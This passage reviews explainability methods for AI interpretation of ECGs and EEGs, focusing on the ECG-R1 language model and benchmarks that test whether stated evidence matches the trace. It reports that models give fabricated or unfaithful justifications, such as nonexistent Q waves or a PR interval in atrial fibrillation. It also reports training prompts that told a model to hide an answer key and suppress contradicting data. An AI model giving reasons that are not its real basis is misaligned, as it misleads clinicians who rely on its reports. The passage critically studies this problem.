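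Doctors have had trouble using these maps. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, showed two physicians maps from a network that predicts a patient's sex from the ECG. The physicians could not connect the marked areas to any consistent part of the trace. They had expected the maps to mark the same part of every heartbeat, but the maps usually did not. An earlier paper, *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, had presented maps of this type as a way to discover new features of the ECG.

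The physicians trusted the network less after seeing the maps. Storås and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the maps, but the network was right only 74% of the time, so less trust may have been reasonable. Only two physicians took part, and neither was a cardiologist. Doctors also have no standard way to tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the maps might have been easier to follow for a condition with known signs.

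A saliency map shows which parts of the signal the network was sensitive to, and a prototype shows a case that the network rated as similar. Neither identifies the feature that mattered. If a map marks a QRS complex, the doctor doesn't know whether its width or its height counted, and if ProtoPMed-EEG shows a matching EEG, the doctor doesn't know in what respect it matches. Prototypes have the advantage that the network's answer depends on them by construction, so the kind of failure that Arends and colleagues found, where the display persists after the network is destroyed, can't occur in the same form.

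### Rudin, London and Ghassemi

Rudin made the general case for such designs in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to an opaque model, because if it were, it could replace the model. Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, and concludes that for some high-stakes decisions nobody should use an opaque model when an interpretable one performs as well.

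The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and medicine has often adopted treatments with a convincing rationale that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that doctors should ask for careful proof that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use, and that insisting on an explanation as well could deprive patients of the more accurate system. Sau and Ng make a similar argument about poorly understood treatments.

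In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warn about explanations added after the fact. They point out that a heat map over part of a lung leaves the doctor to guess what the network found there, and that people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for. They think these methods can help developers examine a model but are a poor way to justify a decision about one patient. Like London, they recommend thorough validation.

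The ECG findings support their warning and Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards. Arends and colleagues found methods that contradicted one another, and Gliner and colleagues' two maps of a slow heartbeat show how easily a doctor could supply a reason that the maps leave out. The warning also applies in part to ProtoPMed-EEG, because its user has to guess what makes two recordings similar.

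Rudin's claim about accuracy holds only in a limited form. ProtoPMed-EEG lost no accuracy, but only its last steps are interpretable, and they rely on an opaque network for the rest. Smisek and colleagues made the whole chain readable with their ECG rules in the 2020 Challenge, but the best networks scored much higher. On this evidence, a designer can make the final step readable with almost no loss of accuracy, but making the whole path from signal to diagnosis readable reduces accuracy.

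London's position fits heart screening better than brain monitoring. An echocardiogram can prove that a network detects weak pumping, even if nobody knows how the network does it. For the EEG patterns, accuracy means agreement with a majority of experts who often disagree, so it is harder to prove. *Rewiring the brain*, a review of AI in epilepsy, describes one attempt. SCORE-AI, a network developed on 30,493 routine EEGs, had a specificity of 90% in a test at several centres, against 73.3% for the consensus of three experts, but its sensitivity was lower, at 86.7% against 93.3%. Whether SCORE-AI did better than the experts depends on how harmful it is to miss an abnormality, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't take into account.

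Shaulian and colleagues think that interpretability matters most for conditions that doctors don't traditionally diagnose from the ECG, because doctors can't tell whether a network relies on physiology or on an artefact in those cases. That is a good reason for developers to examine such a network, but a weaker one for showing doctors an explanation, since they have no established signs to compare it with.

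### What clinicians say they want

Most of the 23 English clinicians discussed earlier would accept an accurate program without an explanation, which is close to London's view. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) quotes an emergency doctor who said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less", because staff were already overwhelmed with information. Others compared the program to their own judgement, which they also could not fully explain. A few wanted explanations, partly to learn a program's weaknesses.

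Their condition is demanding, however. The same clinicians described the ECG programs they already had as "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and some had learned at medical school to ignore them, but they were hopeful about future AI. Their answers show what they would accept from a program known to be accurate, but are little evidence of how they would manage with one that is right 85% of the time and doesn't indicate which of its readings are correct.

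Nearly all the clinicians' enthusiasm was for visual explanations. The researchers showed them an ECG coloured by the length of the QT interval, with cool colours for normal and warm colours for long. The clinicians liked the display but cared much less that it came from explicit rules. Some worried that highlighting one part of a trace would make them neglect the rest.

One junior doctor recalled an ECG on which the machine had printed "STEMI", a heart attack needing immediate treatment. The doctor could not find it on the trace and was "terrified". If the machine had shown the segments behind the diagnosis, the doctor could have accepted or disputed them. But another clinician said that when a program colours in part of a trace, the colour "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". It would add the same weight to a false diagnosis of a heart attack.

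## ECG-R1: a language model trained to follow a written interpretation protocol

A multimodal language model takes in images or signals as well as text, and replies in text. Given an ECG, it can write that the PR interval is normal and that this rules out AV block, much as a cardiologist would. Doctors are more used to this kind of explanation than to a coloured trace or a similar recording. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, trained on texts that follow a textbook procedure for reading an ECG. This training brings written medical knowledge into a learned system, but it doesn't guarantee that the system uses that knowledge to reach its diagnosis.

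### From an ECG to sentences

An encoder network first turns the ECG into lists of numbers. A smaller network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The model then writes its report one word or part of a word at a time, with each piece depending on the ECG, the instructions and the text so far.

This process doesn't require the model to measure the PR interval. The model may write "160 ms" because the encoder captured the interval, or because reports of a normal rhythm usually contain a similar number. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026) quotes two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL, on an ECG with atrial fibrillation. Both reported a sinus rhythm with a PR interval of about 160 ms, although atrial fibrillation has no PR interval.

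### Reasoning written from an answer key

To reduce such errors, Jin and colleagues produced 30,000 training texts for ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a large American hospital collection. A conventional program called FeatureDB measured each heartbeat, including its PR interval, QRS width and ST-segment level. The researchers took the protocol from a chapter of a 2015 textbook and rearranged it into five phases: rate and rhythm, conduction and axis, hypertrophy, infarction and reduced blood supply, and finally the QT interval and blood salts. The protocol contains explicit limits, such as 200 ms for the PR interval.

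The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a general language model, the measurements, the protocol and the existing ECG report, but not the ECG itself. DeepSeek wrote a paragraph for each phase, then a conclusion, a summary and the diagnosis. The researchers prompted it to behave as if an image were available, to use the report "as an answer key" and not to mention that the report existed.

DeepSeek therefore had the diagnosis before it wrote the reasoning. The prompt also required the reasoning to agree with the report, so DeepSeek was likely to omit or explain away measurements that contradicted the report. The instructions for another ECG language model, *CAMEL* (2026), are more explicit: "Do not cite statistics that contradict the diagnosis." A model trained on such texts sees few examples of a measurement changing a conclusion.

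Some of the answer keys probably came from an ECG machine. The prompt has instructions for reports that include the warning "Data quality may affect computer interpretation", which a cardiologist would have no reason to write. So ECG-R1 may have learned some of its diagnoses from an older program.

The protocol seems to have helped. When the researchers trained the same model on the same ECGs, it scored 74.3% for diagnosis with texts from an earlier project that used no protocol and 79.3% with the new texts. Its score for evidence-based reasoning rose from 63 to 78. However, DeepSeek both wrote the new texts and did the scoring, so part of the gain may reflect a bias toward its own style.

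### Two inputs and three rewards

ECG-R1 accepts the ECG as a signal, an image, or both. It combines Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that handles images and text, with a separate encoder for the signal. During training, Jin and colleagues removed one of the two inputs half the time. With the signal alone, the finished model scored 77.9% for diagnosis, while a version trained without these removals scored 36.8%. With both inputs, training with removals lowered the score slightly, from 82.0% to 80.3%.

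The finished model does not include FeatureDB or the protocol prompt. A rule-based program applies its 200 ms limit to every patient, but ECG-R1 has only whatever it retained from training texts that mentioned the limit.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several reports on the same ECG and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward has three parts:

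reward = format + diagnosis + evidence

The format part is 1 if the report contains a reasoning section and 0 if it doesn't. The diagnosis part is the number of correct labels divided by the number of distinct labels across the report and the answer key. If the key lists sinus rhythm and first-degree block, and the report lists both plus hypertrophy, the diagnosis part is 2/3.

For the evidence part of the reward, DeepSeek picked up to three short phrases from each step of the training text. The model's score is the share of those phrases that appear in the same step of its report, averaged over the six steps. The published formula only matches words, so if the phrase is "prolonged PR interval", a report containing "no prolonged PR interval" would apparently get credit too. No part of the reward compares the report with the ECG trace.

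Adding the evidence reward barely changed the diagnosis score, which went from 80.0% to 80.3%, but it raised the points for citing the right leads from 4.7 to 5.8 per report.

### Scores from two language models and four cardiologists

Jin and colleagues tested ECG-R1 on 2,381 ECGs. The language model DeepSeek split each report into separate diagnoses and marked each one against a reference text. The diagnosis score is the percentage of diagnoses marked at least mostly correct. A second language model, GLM-5, then marked the reports again. GEM and PULSE are earlier language models built for ECGs.

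| Model | Diagnosis (%), DeepSeek | Diagnosis (%), GLM-5 | Lead evidence, DeepSeek | Lead evidence, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 5.81 | 4.66 |
| GEM | 74.7 | 79.0 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| PULSE | 66.1 | 70.7 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1-Instant | 31.5 | 31.8 | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 13.4 | 14.5 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Both graders gave ECG-R1 the highest diagnosis score. Its lead in citing evidence is less secure, because GLM-5 scored GEM higher on that measure. Neither grader received the ECG, so they could compare a report with the reference but could not check whether a Q wave it mentioned was on the trace.

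Four cardiologists also rated reports on 100 of the ECGs, using a scale of 1 to 5. For freedom from medical errors, ECG-R1 averaged 4.34, PULSE 3.97, GEM 3.89 and GPT-5.1-Instant 2.83. These are good ratings, though ECG-R1's six-step format must have made its reports easy to recognise. The cardiologists did not read ECGs with and without ECG-R1's help, so the study can't show whether its explanations help doctors catch its mistakes.

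ECG-R1 looks weaker than conventional classifiers. On PTB-XL, the German ECG collection that Zhou and colleagues used, its AUROC for broad groups of diagnoses was 0.817, while their network averaged 0.945 on 71 more specific findings. The tasks differ, and a model that answers in words may not rank patients as finely as one that gives a score, but the gap is wide. On CPSC 2018, a Chinese collection, ECG-R1's AUROC was 0.749, while MERL, a network trained to match ECGs with their reports, reached 0.828.

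An outside test by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), reported in *ECG-RSI*, produced much lower figures. They ran ECG-R1 and PULSE on benchmarks with the same names as those Jin and colleagues had used. The benchmarks include CSN from China, G12EC from Georgia in the United States, and CODE-15% from the Brazilian telehealth service.

| Benchmark | ECG-R1, Jin | ECG-R1, Wang | PULSE, Jin | PULSE, Wang |
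|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSN, accuracy (%) | 90.4 | 44.9 | 85.2 | 45.2 |
| G12EC, accuracy (%) | 84.5 | 47.1 | 78.2 | 43.9 |
| PTB-XL, F1 (%) | 73.7 | 22.9 | 74.8 | 26.1 |
| CPSC 2018, F1 (%) | 51.2 | 17.9 | 57.6 | 14.9 |
| CODE-15%, F1 (%) | 86.7 | 34.6 | 85.4 | 26.8 |

PULSE's scores fell about as far as ECG-R1's, so both drops probably come from how the two teams asked the questions or scored the answers, not from a fault specific to ECG-R1. A newer general model, GPT-5.6-sol, beat ECG-R1 on all seven of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, so the large advantage that ECG-specific models had in Jin and colleagues' tests may not have lasted.

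### Right diagnoses, wrong evidence

Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, tested whether such models can point to the evidence. For each ECG, they first asked whether a given diagnosis was present. They then asked which criterion mattered, whether the finding was there, where on the trace it was, what range its measurement fell in, and whether the findings so far settled the diagnosis. They repeated these questions for every finding the diagnosis required. Two physicians, one a general practitioner and the other a specialist in internal medicine, answered the same questions. These are the results on 73 ECGs from PTB-XL:

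| | ECG-R1 (%) | General practitioner (%) | Specialist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer on the diagnosis correct | 84.9 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Presence of the finding correct | 73.1 | 89.6 | 93.4 |
| Right stretch of the trace | 25.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Right range for the measurement | 29.9 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Every step correct | 8.2 | 56.2 | 71.2 |

ECG-R1 was nearly as good as the physicians at diagnosis but far worse at identifying the evidence for it. Random guessing would find the right stretch of the trace about 25% of the time and the right range 20% of the time.

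Oh and colleagues also tested ECG-R1 with another patient's ECG in place of the right one. On the full set from PTB-XL, its first answers fell from 86% correct to 54%, close to guessing, so it uses the ECG for the diagnosis. It still got almost as far through the later steps, completing an average of 1.5 of the four steps for each finding, compared with 1.8 with the right ECG. The model seems to have used the ECG more for an overall impression than for measurements.

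The test put ECG-R1 at a disadvantage because it supplied only the image, not the signal, and used a format unlike the one ECG-R1 had learned. Even when Oh and colleagues supplied all the correct findings, ECG-R1 often replied that it needed more, and it got only 23% of the diagnoses right. When it could answer only yes or no, it got about 90% right. The unfamiliar format therefore explains part of the 8%, but it doesn't adequately explain why ECG-R1 chose the wrong range for a measurement.

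Other models have the same problem. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, had a language model write a short program for each finding in a report and run it on the signal. For irregular beats, for instance, the program measured the intervals between beats. They tested this method on 1,000 notes written by cardiologists. It confirmed 83% of the findings, and every finding in 67% of the notes. When they reversed the descriptions, for example from a wide QRS complex to a narrow one, it confirmed every finding in only 12% of the notes.

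Of the four models compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent results, but the method confirmed every finding in only about 15% of its texts. Longer texts contain more findings that can fail, so the comparison with cardiologists' notes is a little unfair. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed an infarction but justified it with deep Q waves that were not on the trace. Across models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and findings that matched the signal was only 0.18. A doctor therefore can't assume that the reasons given for a correct diagnosis are true.

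### Lengthening the PR interval

In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, ECG-R1 diagnosed left ventricular hypertrophy and cited an R wave (the upward peak of the QRS complex) of 1.34 millivolts in lead aVL, which is above the protocol's limit, equivalent to 1.1 millivolts. The original report did not mention hypertrophy, so a cardiologist might want to measure the wave.

A rule-based program could print the same sentence. If the cardiologist found that the wave was really 0.9 millivolts, the program's diagnosis would lose its support, because the program had reached it by comparing the measured voltage with the limit. Construe's hypotheses are tied to measurements in the same way. With ECG-R1, the cardiologist would know that the statement was false but not whether the diagnosis depended on it. The network might have recognised hypertrophy from the general shape of the trace and then written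 a number to match.

Altering the signal would help to tell these possibilities apart. A researcher could take an ECG with a PR interval of 160 ms, move every P wave 80 ms earlier, and confirm that the interval now measures 240 ms. A rule-based program that measured it correctly would change both the interval and the diagnosis. A language model could respond in four ways:

| PR interval in the text | Diagnosis | What it would suggest |
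|---|---|---|
| About 240 ms | First-degree block | Both follow the signal |
| Still about 160 ms | First-degree block | The diagnosis did not come from the stated interval |
| About 240 ms | Still normal | The model did not apply the criterion |
| Still about 160 ms | Still normal | The model missed the change |

The first result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the network could have worked out the interval and the diagnosis separately. A second experiment would keep the signal the same but change "160 ms" to "240 ms" partway through the report, then let the model continue. If it then diagnosed first-degree block, the written finding would have affected the diagnosis. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) uses this kind of edit on other medical models, with controls for the possibility that a model follows whatever text it receives.

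Nobody appears to have run either experiment on ECG-R1, though Wang and colleagues have built most of what the first one needs. Their program edits one feature of an ECG, such as the PR interval, and measures the result. The edited PR intervals missed their targets by an average of less than 8 ms, which is small compared with a change of 80 ms. Two physicians reviewed 40 of these edits and gave them an average of 0.80 out of 1 for achieving the intended change and 0.78 for leaving everything else unchanged, so an experimenter would have to discard some. Wang and colleagues used the edited ECGs to write training questions, not to test whether a model's stated finding and diagnosis change together.

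Other experiments test less directly whether a model's diagnosis depends on the finding it states. *ExECG* (2026) altered an ECG until an ordinary classifier's probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.0005 to 0.77, but a classifier outputs no finding to compare with its answer. *CARE-ECG* (2026) can answer questions about how a different measurement would change the diagnosis, but it derives the answer from its own causal model instead of reading an altered ECG. In *ECG-LLM* (2026), a language model's reports became incoherent when random noise replaced the ECG. This shows that the reports depend on the ECG, but not that the diagnosis depends on the stated finding.

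### Measuring outside the language model

Another approach is to have a separate program make the measurements. Oh and colleagues built such a system to produce the correct answers for their benchmark. A neural network finds the waves, and written rules derive the findings and diagnosis from them. For example, if the PR interval exceeds 200 ms in most beats, the system records a prolonged PR interval. A logic diagram then combines such findings into one of 17 diagnoses. Three specialists in internal medicine checked the diagrams.

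Every diagnosis from this system follows from its stated findings, and a doctor can check each one. On a public test collection, the network found 97.8% of P waves, and 93.7% of the P waves it reported were real. We don't know how accurate the diagnoses are on ordinary patients, because Oh and colleagues kept only clear cases in which the system agreed with the existing label. For example, they left out an ECG with a PR interval of 205 ms because it was too close to the limit.

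Wang and colleagues use measurements during training instead. Their system looks for a language model's weaknesses, edits ECGs to create examples of them, and accepts a question only if the measured signal supports the answer. Three rounds raised a general model's average accuracy on four question sets from 34.6% to 56.0%, and its average F1 on three classification tasks from 24.3% to 34.0%. Its overall average rose to 46.6, only slightly above GPT-5.6-sol's 44.5. The edited ECGs may have contributed little to these gains. In a separate comparison, adding them improved the overall average by 1.3 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs.

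The two physicians also reviewed the questions written for 240 edited ECGs. Every question was based on a measured signal, but the explanations were still less reliable than the answers. The physicians gave the answers an average of 0.88 for correctness and the explanations an average of 0.76 for being supported by the trace.

Developers can also put the rules inside the network. In a student dissertation, *Automated ECG Diagnosis using an Explainable AI Framework*, Fang (2023) wrote ECG rules in formal logic and built them into a neural network. The network produced a report of how it had reached each diagnosis, and Fang found that the rules improved performance. But the report includes the network's estimates of ECG features, so a doctor would still have to compare them with the trace.

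*ECG-Agent* (2026) describes a language model that can get intervals from NeuroKit2, a standard signal-processing package, and a diagnosis from a separate trained classifier. A PR interval in its reply can therefore be a real measurement rather than a number that merely sounds likely. But the classifier doesn't use that measurement, so the reply could give a PR interval of 240 ms alongside a diagnosis that doesn't take it into account.
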